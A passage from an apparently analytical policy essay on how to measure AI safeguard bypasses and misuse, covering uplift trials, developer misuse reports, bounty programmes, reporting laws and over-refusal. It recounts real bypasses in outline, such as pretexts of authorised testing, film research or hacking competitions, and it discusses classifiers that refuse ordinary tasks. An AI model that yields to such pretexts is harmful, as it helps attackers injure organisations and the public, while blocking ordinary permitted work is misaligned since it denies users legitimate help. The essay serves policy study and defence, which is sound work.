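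The length of a trial can hide or exaggerate the benefit of using a model. If a model saves people six days, a short trial may show a large difference in success, while a long one may show none because the group without the model has caught up. Both results are valid, and which one matters more depends on how long an attacker is willing to wait.

### Testing the safeguard itself

Hong and colleagues left the safety classifiers off, and Anthropic mostly used "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse. This makes sense for measuring what a model could do in the worst case, but the results would be the same whether the model on sale had excellent safeguards or none.

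Zhang and colleagues tested models with their safeguards on. They report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in biology. The finding is worrying, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Participants may have had difficulties they didn't mention, and many of the benchmark questions may have been ones that developers were content to let their models answer. The study also had no group using the same models without safeguards, so we can't tell how much the safeguards reduced the gain from using a model.

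A trial of a safeguard would need at least three groups: one with ordinary tools, one with the protected model, and one with the same model without the safeguard. Suppose 10% of the first group succeed, 14% of the second, and 30% of the third. The unprotected model adds 20 percentage points and the protected one adds 4, so the safeguard removes 80% of the gain. A fourth group could receive the protected model and a published bypass, since a real attacker can copy a bypass without being able to invent it.

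The participants would need a reason to try hard, such as a prize, and enough time to try repeatedly. Account bans and monitoring would have to work as they do for real customers. Participants blocked by one model should also be free to switch to another, because an attacker could do the same.

Choosing the task is harder. A harmless stand-in may not set off the safeguard, since a good classifier should allow questions about, for example, a virus used in gene therapy. Researchers could retrain the classifier to treat the harmless task as forbidden, much as Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse ordinary maths. But then they would be testing a modified safeguard, and would have to argue that it works about as well as the real one.

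### Common measures and ethical limits

Existing trials are difficult to compare. Of the nine public evaluations Vaccaro and colleagues list, four have no reported sample size, and data has been released for only one, OpenAI's from 2024. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was 2.1 in one Anthropic trial of planning how to acquire biological weapons, 1.5 in a later trial of the same kind, and 1.32 in a trial of reconstructing a virus. Without common tasks and methods, a reader can't tell how much of that variation comes from the model.

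They propose that every study test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone group matters because a user may just be passing on the model's work, as the results for Mythos Preview suggest. Researchers would register their plans in advance, and government AI institutes would keep the sensitive details confidential. Regulators could then set thresholds, and developers could grade the severity of a bypass by a measure others can check.

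Full trials are too slow to repeat for every release. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and by then the models they had tested were out of date. Anthropic says it may skip trials for models that don't advance the frontier. Vaccaro and colleagues would predict the gain from a new model's benchmark scores, using equations fitted to earlier trials, and keep human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. The plan is reasonable, but it needs many more good trials than exist. Written tests and laboratory work have also given different results, which suggests that the predictions could be badly wrong.

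Better statistics won't remove some limits of these trials. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, and even working with a harmless substitute teaches volunteers skills that a few might misuse. Publishing details of where people got stuck could help an attacker, so Hong and colleagues had biosecurity and national security experts approve publication. Hacking trials are easier to make realistic because people can attack a closed test network without hurting anyone.

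Vaccaro and colleagues would judge a stand-in task by how well it predicts gains on similar tasks. That can work among harmless tasks, but evaluators still have to assume that the pattern holds for the weapon itself. The volunteers also differ from attackers, who choose their own targets, can buy help and may keep trying for years.

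## What records of real misuse can and cannot show

Records of what criminals and armed groups do with AI models are the only direct evidence of realized harm, because trials with volunteers have to stop before anyone gets hurt. These records show that some people get past safeguards and go on to do damage, but they rarely show how much of that damage would have happened anyway. They are also almost useless for estimating the risk of a rare disaster.

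### What developers find on their own systems

Developers have the most detailed records because they can examine the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, which describes how the company investigates misuse, staff find suspicious activity through detection tools, tips from partners and public sources. They then try to work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was, before banning the accounts.

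Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from scams to biological misuse. In one case, an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces, according to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that only one case involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and that it concerned distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The stronger safeguards may have worked, but there was also much less opportunity to misuse these models, because Fable was on public sale for only about two of the nine months and Mythos went only to selected partners.

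An earlier Anthropic report covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these, or about 560 accounts, had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. That is enough to show that such requests regularly succeed. But the number of accounts doesn't measure the number of attacks, because one criminal may hold twenty accounts and another may never run the program he asked for. Anthropic also can't count the people it failed to notice, so a rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection.

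OpenAI and Google publish similar reports. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Google's analysts had reached a similar conclusion in January 2025, but by November they had found malware that queried a language model while it ran. They also described a hacker linked to China whom Gemini first refused to help, then helped after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition.

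The Next Web sums up Anthropic's 2026 findings on hacking as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". All three companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't check it against the conversations. It is plausible, since most of the attacks the companies describe use familiar methods, but it deserves less trust than their admissions that people used their products to commit crimes.

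### Extortion, insurgency and automated hacking

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed an extortion campaign that is one of the better-documented cases of misuse. One attacker used Claude's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. The agent looked for weak points, collected passwords, helped decide which files to take and wrote ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The attacker had told Claude that the work was authorised security testing, so this was a bypass, and the thefts were realized harm.

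Anthropic could connect the two because it had the logs, but the logs can't show what the attacker would have done without Claude. Gangs were running extortion schemes like this before language models existed, and Anthropic's main point was that one person had done the work of a team. That person might otherwise have hired accomplices, attacked three organisations instead of 17, or given up.

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in Nigeria. They told her that both main factions had set up AI units, which used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to improve explosives, repair weapons and plan attacks, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The models sometimes refused, but members who had received training then found ways around the restrictions or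 switched accounts. One commander said that claiming to need the details for a film could be enough, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

These accounts describe both bypasses and useful help. One man said that AI had told the group which chemicals would make its bombs more powerful. Another said the group had learned to send 20 fighters on some attacks where it had once sent 200. But Juelich doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Some of the advice also harmed the group. One faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could clear defensive trenches, and 18 of them died in training while eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

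The interviews are strong evidence that organised groups could get past safeguards at the time, because both factions described similar training and methods. They are weaker evidence about today's models, since most of the use dates from 2024 and the companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since then. Juelich did not test whether the same tricks still work.

Her caution can disappear when others summarise the findings. OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated statement that the misuse "directly improved their operational capabilities". The statement presents what former members said as established fact, and anyone who counts incidents in the database will count it that way. The evidence on some other groups is much thinner. DW reports that researchers believe JNIM,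 an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, has used AI to modify drones.

ARTEX raises a different problem because there may have been no safeguard to bypass. It is an open-source program that uses AI to test a network by attacking it, and hackers began misusing it within weeks of its July 2026 release, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). ARTEX was reportedly behind an October attack that compromised the European Commission (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

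Attackers combine such programs with a language model, either an open one or a commercial one accessed through an illegal reseller. If the model was open, they could have removed its refusals themselves. If they bought commercial access, the developer's refusals, account checks and monitoring may all have failed. The public does not appear to know which model was used in the Commission attack, so the attack counts as harm, but nobody can attribute it to the failure of a particular safeguard.

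### What official warnings and breach counts add

Governments can see attacks that no developer has noticed, and their view of the danger changed quickly in late 2026. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not risen in step with the record number of software repairs that summer. On 24 November, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, so the lack of harm seen in September was a poor guide to even the next two months.

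The agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about AI agents exploiting ordinary security mistakes. Martin reports that the NCSC said the agents' tools "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker, but that the agents contribute to "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true because the attacker could already have used the same tools by hand, but an agent works faster, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run.

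*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of these attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold in a network. A foothold is hard to classify as realized harm because staff may find the intruder before any damage is done, or the intruder may do serious damage a month later.

The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). (An executive order tells US agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) The warning lists signs that network owners can use to recognise an automated attack, including very fast decisions, quick changes to requests that fail and, for ARTEX, sometimes the word "artex" in the traffic. Network owners can use these signs to identify the attack program but not the language model running it. Attackers can also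 disguise their traffic, for example by labelling it "authorized".

The notice does not include the number of attacks. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the FBI did not identify the targeted agencies or announce any arrests, and that the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks. This is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks are happening and causing concern, but nobody could calculate a rate from it.

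Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the daily rate rose about fivefold. From April to mid-October it received 2,094 reports, compared with 1,256 in the previous fiscal year.

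An increase that large is very unlikely to be chance, but the reports don't show what caused it. *Double Trouble* describes AI's role in many of the breaches as a belief rather than a finding. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so a surge in reports may partly reflect companies searching harder for breaches. The regulator's figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms. Its count of 260 million people whose data leaked, about twice Japan's population, includes many people more than once.

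Even the number of attacks is uncertain. On 13 November an attack on one data service, KARTE, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the regulator had received in the previous six and a half months. A private survey counted only 237 breaches in all of November, evidently because it counted them differently.

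### Why nobody sees the whole chain

To show that a safeguard's failure caused harm, an investigator has to connect a conversation to an attack, and the attack to a loss. Different people usually hold different parts of the evidence. The developer has the conversation but may not know what the user did next. The victim has the damaged computers but can't tell from the malware whether a person or a model wrote it. If the police catch the attacker, they may have his laptop.

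A criminal who runs an open model on his own computer leaves no record with any developer and has no account to close. Illegal resellers cause a similar problem, because what looks to the developer like one busy customer may be hundreds of people. Taking a tool off the internet may not help much either. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup reports that a scan had found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels by late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after 8 October. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and authorised testers, so these figures aren't a count of criminals.

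Attackers who switch models can make a safeguard look better or worse than it is. Suppose Anthropic improves its safeguards and a gang moves from Claude to an open model. Anthropic's records will show less misuse, while the police will see as many attacks as before. The company may conclude that the safeguard succeeded, even though the attacks continued. The police may conclude that it achieved nothing, but the gang may now be using a weaker model and doing less damage per attack. Measuring that reduction requires an estimate of the damage the gang would have done with Claude.

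Developers also have reasons not to look closely for misuse. Gleave cites legal scholars who warn that companies may avoid documenting their models' risks because the record could help someone sue them for negligence. This skews even honest comparisons between companies, because a developer that investigates thoroughly and publishes its cases will seem to have more misuse than one that does neither.

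### How little a clean record proves

Researchers can at least study many cases of frequent crimes such as fraud and hacking, but there seem to be no cases of the disasters that most worry governments, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) treats the first large AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as still to come, and makes nine predictions about how it will happen.

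A simple calculation shows how little a record of zero events proves. Suppose each of *n* independent trials has the same chance *p* of producing a disaster. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

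Suppose six companies have each sold powerful models for four years without a disaster. If each company's year counts as one trial, *n* is 24 and the bound is 3/24, or 12.5% per company per year (11.7% if the equation is solved exactly). If each company's risk were 11.7%, the chance that at least one of the six would have a disaster in the fifth year would be about 53%, and the four years without one are not enough on their own to rule that out.

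Few people think the risk is that high, but mainly for reasons other than the clean record. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), for example, considers how often terrorists attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how severe the result is. It finds that AI help with planning raises the first two, but that major barriers to carrying out an attack still limit severity. This argument is reasonable, and it rests almost entirely on knowledge of weapons and terrorists.

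Lowering the upper bound to one in a thousand per company per year would take 3,000 company-years, or 500 years for six companies. Counting each person as a trial instead of each company-year doesn't solve this problem. If 10,000 people bypassed a safeguard last year and none caused a disaster, the upper bound is only 0.03% per person. But if another 10,000 bypass it next year, a 0.03% chance each would still mean three disasters on average.

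The assumptions also make the clean record look more informative than it is. The trials differ because a 2026 model can do far more than a 2023 one, so the early years are poor evidence about the present. The trials are also not independent, since one published bypass can help many attackers. If only the latest year is relevant, the six companies provide six trials, and the exact bound rises to 39% per company per year.

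A regulator who judged safeguards only by disasters would therefore have almost nothing to go on until the first one.

### Counting near misses

Aviation and nuclear power have the same difficulty. Crashes and meltdowns are too rare to be the main source of lessons, so both industries study near misses, events that could have led to a disaster but didn't.

The American system for reporting near misses in the air grew out of a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties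 for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

Nuclear regulators also try to estimate how close each near miss came to an accident. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time, partly because the reactor was running at low power. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania ended in a partial meltdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now estimates the chance that an event that did no harm would have damaged the reactor core, and it counts the event as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million.

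The same arithmetic could work for bypasses. Suppose specialists review 41 of them and judge that 40 each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, while one had a 1 in 20 chance. The expected number of catastrophes is 40 × 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.09, and that one bypass accounts for more than half of it. Counting bypasses would have given all 41 equal weight, and counting catastrophes would have given a total of zero.

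The estimates would be much less reliable than those for a reactor, because engineers know how often valves stick, whereas attackers look for the worst moment for a safeguard to fail. Even rough estimates could still help a developer decide which bypass to fix first.

AI developers have no equivalent of the pilots' system. In October 2025, Gleave's co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to report a universal bypass, with evidence that it had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon. Gleave says Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of bypasses involving such weapons, but testers must sign agreements that bar them from telling other developers or the public. That repeats United's mistake, because a bypass that works on one company's model often works on another's.

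### What the law makes developers report

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written rules for reporting serious AI incidents. For misuse, the rules that apply now or will soon apply are almost entirely about harm.

| Rule | Trigger words most relevant to misuse | Would a bypass alone count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No |
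| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in 2025 | "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" | Yes, if it was serious enough |
| The RAISE Act as later amended, in force from January 2027 | Largely the same as California's | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | An incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or other serious harm | No |

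California sets a very high threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The extortion of 17 organisations would almost certainly not have met the harm threshold, nor would any of the shootings behind the lawsuits against OpenAI.

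The European rule has a much lower threshold, since one death can be enough and the link to the model can be indirect. Developers who sign the code, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, must report a death within ten days of learning that their model was involved. The code mentions near misses as something to include in the report on a serious incident, so a developer with near misses but no serious incident would have no such report to put them in.

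The first version of New York's act came closest to aviation's approach. It covered a "critical failure" of technical controls that was evidence of increased risk, even if nobody had been harmed. A universal bypass of a model's protections against biological weapons would probably have qualified. The Fable 5 bypass would have been a harder case, because Anthropic could have argued that repairs to easy flaws were not evidence of increased risk. Legislators dropped this wording when they aligned the act with California's.

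California's SB 53 also contains a baseline, which differs from the one Anthropic used in June. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a library or a search engine as an existing source of the information, but not a competitor's chatbot. This prevents developers from each excusing their own model on the grounds that other developers' models provide the same information.

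California requires developers to report one kind of precursor to harm, even if nobody gets hurt. A developer must file a report if its model deceives it to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". But the developer doesn't have to report a user deceiving the model to get around safeguards until harm occurs, even if the risk rises just as much.

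## How each standard changes what testers and developers do

A company that only has to report harm, as in California, has little reason to look for bypasses that haven't hurt anyone yet. Fines, prizes and bad publicity also affect what people look for and what they admit to finding. A standard that measures risk well in a laboratory could therefore work badly once money or blame depends on it.

### Penalties for acts and penalties for harm

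In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Harvard law and economics professor Steven Shavell distinguishes penalties that depend on what someone did from penalties that depend on the result. A city that fines a hotel for operating without sprinklers, whether or not there is a fire, is using an act-based sanction. If the hotel pays only when guests get hurt, the sanction is harm-based. For an AI developer, the act would be releasing a model with a weak safeguard, and a bypass would be evidence that the safeguard was weak.

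With a harm-based sanction, officials don't have to estimate the risk in advance. In Shavell's example, an official who doesn't know how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire can't set a sensible fine for leaving it there, but a court can make the owner pay for an actual injury. The owner presumably knows the site better and can decide how much to spend on making it safe.

That works only if the owner expects to pay in full. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell supposes that a company spends *x* on care, which leaves a chance *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best amount for society minimises

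*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

The company instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the company's assets. It can't pay more than it has, so its bill is the smaller of *h* and *y*. If *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the company spends too little on care.

Suppose a better safeguard would cost a developer $300 million a year, mostly in lost sales. Without it, the model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $100 billion. With it, the chance is close to zero. The safeguard therefore prevents about $1 billion in expected harm a year, well above its cost. But the developer has only $20 billion in assets, and there is a 50% chance that nobody will trace the disaster to its model. Its expected liability is 0.01 × 0.5 × $20 billion = $100 million a year, so it saves money by doing without the safeguard. Doubling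 the damages to offset the chance of escaping detection wouldn't help, because the developer couldn't pay them. Liability would change its decision only if it had more than $60 billion in assets.

An act-based penalty, imposed for releasing the model without the safeguard, avoids both problems. Any fine over $300 million a year would be enough if it were certain to be imposed, and the company could afford to pay it.

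It is hard to know when to impose the fine. If the model is too weak to help an attacker much, the chance of disaster might be 0.01%. The expected harm is then $10 million, and the fine would push the developer to spend $300 million to avoid it. An official who saw only the bypass might not be able to tell this model from a more capable one. Shavell's *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (1990) describes the same need for information in criminal law. Punishing attempts is a cheap way to raise the chance that people who take harmful risks are punished, but a court can't set the right punishment without some idea of how likely the harm was and how bad it would have been. A test of capability gain could supply part of that information about a bypass.

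In *The Scope of Punishment*, Garoupa and Obidzinski use a simple model where offenders don't mind risk. They find that act-based and harm-based penalties deter equally well, but act-based penalties punish more people. If 100 developers each took the 1% risk in the example, officials would fine all 100 for the act, but on average no more than one would have to pay for a disaster.

Officials often can't tell how dangerous each company is, so in Shavell's model in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), they set one standard to suit the average. The safest companies then spend too much on care and the most dangerous too little. A rule against every bypass would have much the same effect if it treated a hobbyist's chatbot and a Mythos-class model alike. When liability gives companies some incentive to be careful, but not enough, Shavell finds it best to combine liability with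 a minimum standard. When companies are too poor or too rarely sued for liability to matter, he would rely on the standard alone. Ordinary fraud seems closer to the first situation, and a disaster that would bankrupt any developer is closer to the second. He thinks existing law roughly follows this pattern, and he concludes that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints.

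### What bounties reward

Shavell treats a reward as a negative penalty, so similar reasoning applies to bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. Suppose a developer offered $500 for any bypass. If a trivial one takes two hours to find and a serious one takes 200, testers earn $250 an hour for trivial finds and $2.50 for serious ones, so the developer could expect many trivial reports.

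The biggest prizes have gone to universal bypasses. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a 2025 contest with eight levels. OpenAI (2025) offered similar prizes for breaking GPT-5's protections against biological and chemical misuse. OpenAI changed the test for a later model in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), and in July OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent and doubled the main prize.

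| Programme | Test | Prize for one bypass that passes it all | Prize for passing it with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's challenge, 2025 | Eight levels | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | Ten questions | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Five questions | $25,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, ongoing since July 2026 | A preset biology challenge | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |

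These terms are mostly conduct-based. A tester has to get answers to a fixed list of questions but doesn't have to show that an attacker would learn anything new. In OpenAI's programmes for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the tester also has to avoid triggering moderation. Requiring one bypass to work on every question is a sensible way to screen out trivial finds without requiring proof of danger. In an earlier test of its classifiers, Anthropic also required detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, so a bypass didn't count if the model complied but gave rambling answers.

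Under this requirement, though, a tester who can reliably unlock only the most dangerous question on OpenAI's list is entitled to nothing. A smaller prize for using several bypasses partly solves this. Two of the four teams that won money in Anthropic's challenge had passed all eight levels with separate bypasses, and they might never have come forward if only universal bypasses had won prizes. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, although the two advertised prizes came to only $30,000, so it used its discretion in the testers' favour on that occasion.

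Most testers earn nothing. The prizes in Anthropic's challenge averaged about $160 for each of the 339 participants, who together had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. In the earlier test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, about 16 hours each. Many of them were probably hoping for recognition as well as money, which gives them a reason to publicise whatever they find.

Only a few cases suggest that testers chase headlines. In the clearest one, a hacker announced a bypass of Fable 5 just after its launch. According to SecurityWeek's Kovacs, Anthropic found that Fable had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. If Anthropic was right, the announcement got more attention than the finding deserved. The claim that bounties attract many trivial reports is still only a prediction, because companies don't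 publish what they receive or reject.

Some developers avoid the problem by not paying for bypasses. In Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said that many bug bounties excluded jailbreaks, and that people broadly recognised that every deployed model was "jailbreakable to some extent". A company that promised to pay for every bypass of such a model would be taking on an open-ended expense. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its main security bounty, which covers its infrastructure and code, and asks people to email them to a separate address.

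According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", sent no acknowledgement and gave them nowhere to describe the method. They also dispute Google's reason, since some defences can block a whole class of bypasses from a few examples.

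Other researchers have run into the same exclusions. Futurism reports that Michael Fire and Lior Rokach warned several developers about a universal bypass. Some never replied, and others said it was outside the scope of their bounties. An exclusion adopted to keep out trivial reports may also keep developers from learning about serious problems they need to fix.

### What over-blocking costs

A developer that expects blame for every bypass, and none for refusing a reasonable request, will refuse too much. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A wider safety margin would block five more dangerous requests and another 20,000 harmless ones. The developer will widen the margin, even though doing so blocks 4,000 harmless requests for each additional dangerous one. Someone judging by outcomes would first ask what the five people could have done with the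 answers.

Fable 5 is the best-documented example. The government's objections can explain why Anthropic added a classifier after the Amazon bypass, but not why the safety margin was wide at launch, which came from Anthropic's own worry about hacking and biology. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Fortune at launch that the company was already working on improvements.

Fable 5's safeguards also affected ordinary tasks. Before launch, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the model on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten ordinary tests of ability. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the system switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks. On those tasks, a developer using Fable through Anthropic's API without that switch turned on would have got a refusal.

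Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, compares Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for trusted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. Because both versions have some safeguards, the gap of about five percentage points doesn't measure the safeguards' full effect on performance. Some of the gap may also come from tasks that look enough like hacking for Anthropic to want them blocked.

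In August, Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier and reported that, in its tests, the system switched to a weaker model about 85% less often on biology questions. The old classifier had triggered switches even on healthcare questions, such as how to read a lab result. If the new classifier catches as many dangerous requests as the old one, most of the earlier switches made nobody safer. The 85% figure doesn't show whether it does, because it measures how often the system switched models, not how many dangerous requests the classifier missed.

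Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon report, argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that every American developer, not just Anthropic, is now under pressure to over-block so that officials don't single it out for export controls. She adds that most organisations that need help with security will never qualify for Mythos, so they are limited to what Fable will answer, while attackers use foreign and open models. Her account of Fable's new classifier matches Anthropic's, but her claim about other developers is still a prediction. Developers also face some pressure to block less, because customers complain about refusals and can leave. The biology update and Fable 5.1 both reduced false alarms within a few months of the relaunch.

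Fear of bypasses can also lead a developer to hide its safeguards. At launch, Fable 5 handled some flagged requests outside hacking and biology without telling users. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take time to get right because they must withstand probing. It said it could target hidden ones more narrowly and ship them quickly with very few false alarms. Two days after the launch, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to notify users. Hidden safeguards may well have inconvenienced fewer people, but those affected couldn't tell why their answers were poor.

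Anthropic even charges customers for requests that its biology classifier blocks before Fable has written anything. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. This is a small act-based penalty, because people pay for trying whether or not the answer would have taught them anything. Honest customers also pay when the classifier misjudges their questions, which is a good reason to limit the charge, as Anthropic does, to the categories in which it reports the fewest false alarms.

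### Asking testers to prove danger

If developers paid only for bypasses that gave someone a harmful capability, they would get fewer trivial reports and have less reason to block harmless requests. But testers would then have to prove that a bypass provided such a capability, and the proof could be dangerous.

Under the rules of Anthropic's main bounty, as in ordinary security research, researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it exists. A tester who finds a hole in a company's payment system shows that she could read one customer's record and doesn't download the rest. To prove that a model gives working instructions for a chemical weapon, she would have to extract the whole procedure, because the first few sentences can't establish that the full instructions would work. The procedure would then be on her laptop and in her email. When Barton-Cooper reported his bypass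 to SpaceXAI, he sent redacted screenshots, which were enough to show that the model had complied, but a chemist could not have checked the missing steps.

Testers also take a legal risk, because asking a model for harmful material breaks most developers' terms of use. Companies that run security bounties usually promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this promise may not clearly apply where the programme excludes jailbreaks. A tester who must collect a complete weapon recipe to get paid has more reason to worry than one who can stop at the first sentence of the model's answer.

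A person with no training can see that a model has stopped refusing, but only a specialist can tell whether it has given a workable route to a nerve agent, and another specialist may be needed to say whether that route was already in the literature. Such specialists are scarce, and many independent testers don't know any. Capability tests would therefore favour testers at large organisations, although a bypass that an amateur can find is in some ways more worrying than one that only an expert can find.

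Judging capability also takes time. Anthropic promises to begin countering the most severe class of jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity", and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels round the clock. Confirmation should be quick if criminals are already using a bypass to attack a power grid, but could take weeks if the bypass might help a biologist. The bypass would keep working in the meantime unless the developer blocked it provisionally. This delay is a reasonable prediction, but nobody seems to have measured how much longer developers take to respond when they have to assess capability first.

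There is better evidence that a capability test helps developers dismiss reports. In its answer to the hacker in June, Anthropic denied that there had been a bypass, saying Fable hadn't written some of the outputs, and argued that the others offered no meaningful help. A purely conduct-based standard would have allowed only the first defence. Anthropic's draft severity scale formalizes the second, since Anthropic rates any jailbreak with no capability gain as informational, however widely it works. Anthropic later also argued that Fable had added little in the disputed tests of Fable 5.1.

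Dismissing a report can be justified, because some reports are worthless. Outsiders usually can't see the evidence they would need to tell an honest dismissal from a convenient one.

### Self-grading and secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object that developers grade reports about their own models, often by rules they don't publish. A developer that advertises how long its model withstood attack has a reason to decide that a new bypass doesn't count. They report that the same finding might get the top rating from one company and little interest from another. A critic of OpenAI's bounties makes a similar point in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Outsiders can't tell whether the small number of known payouts means that the safeguards are strong, that few people have tried to bypass them, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money.

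Non-disclosure agreements make this harder to check. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5 covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so a tester whose report OpenAI rejected could not publish it for others to judge. Anthropic's weapons bounty, which offered up to $25,000 in May 2025, has comparable terms. The company's programme for hacking bypasses of Fable 5, which opened after the suspension, is very different.

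| | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's weapons bounty | Anthropic's hacking programme for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Payment | $50,000 for a universal bypass | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | None |
| Who grades | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Publishing | Under a non-disclosure agreement | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the tester and Anthropic agree on timing |
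| Telling other developers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

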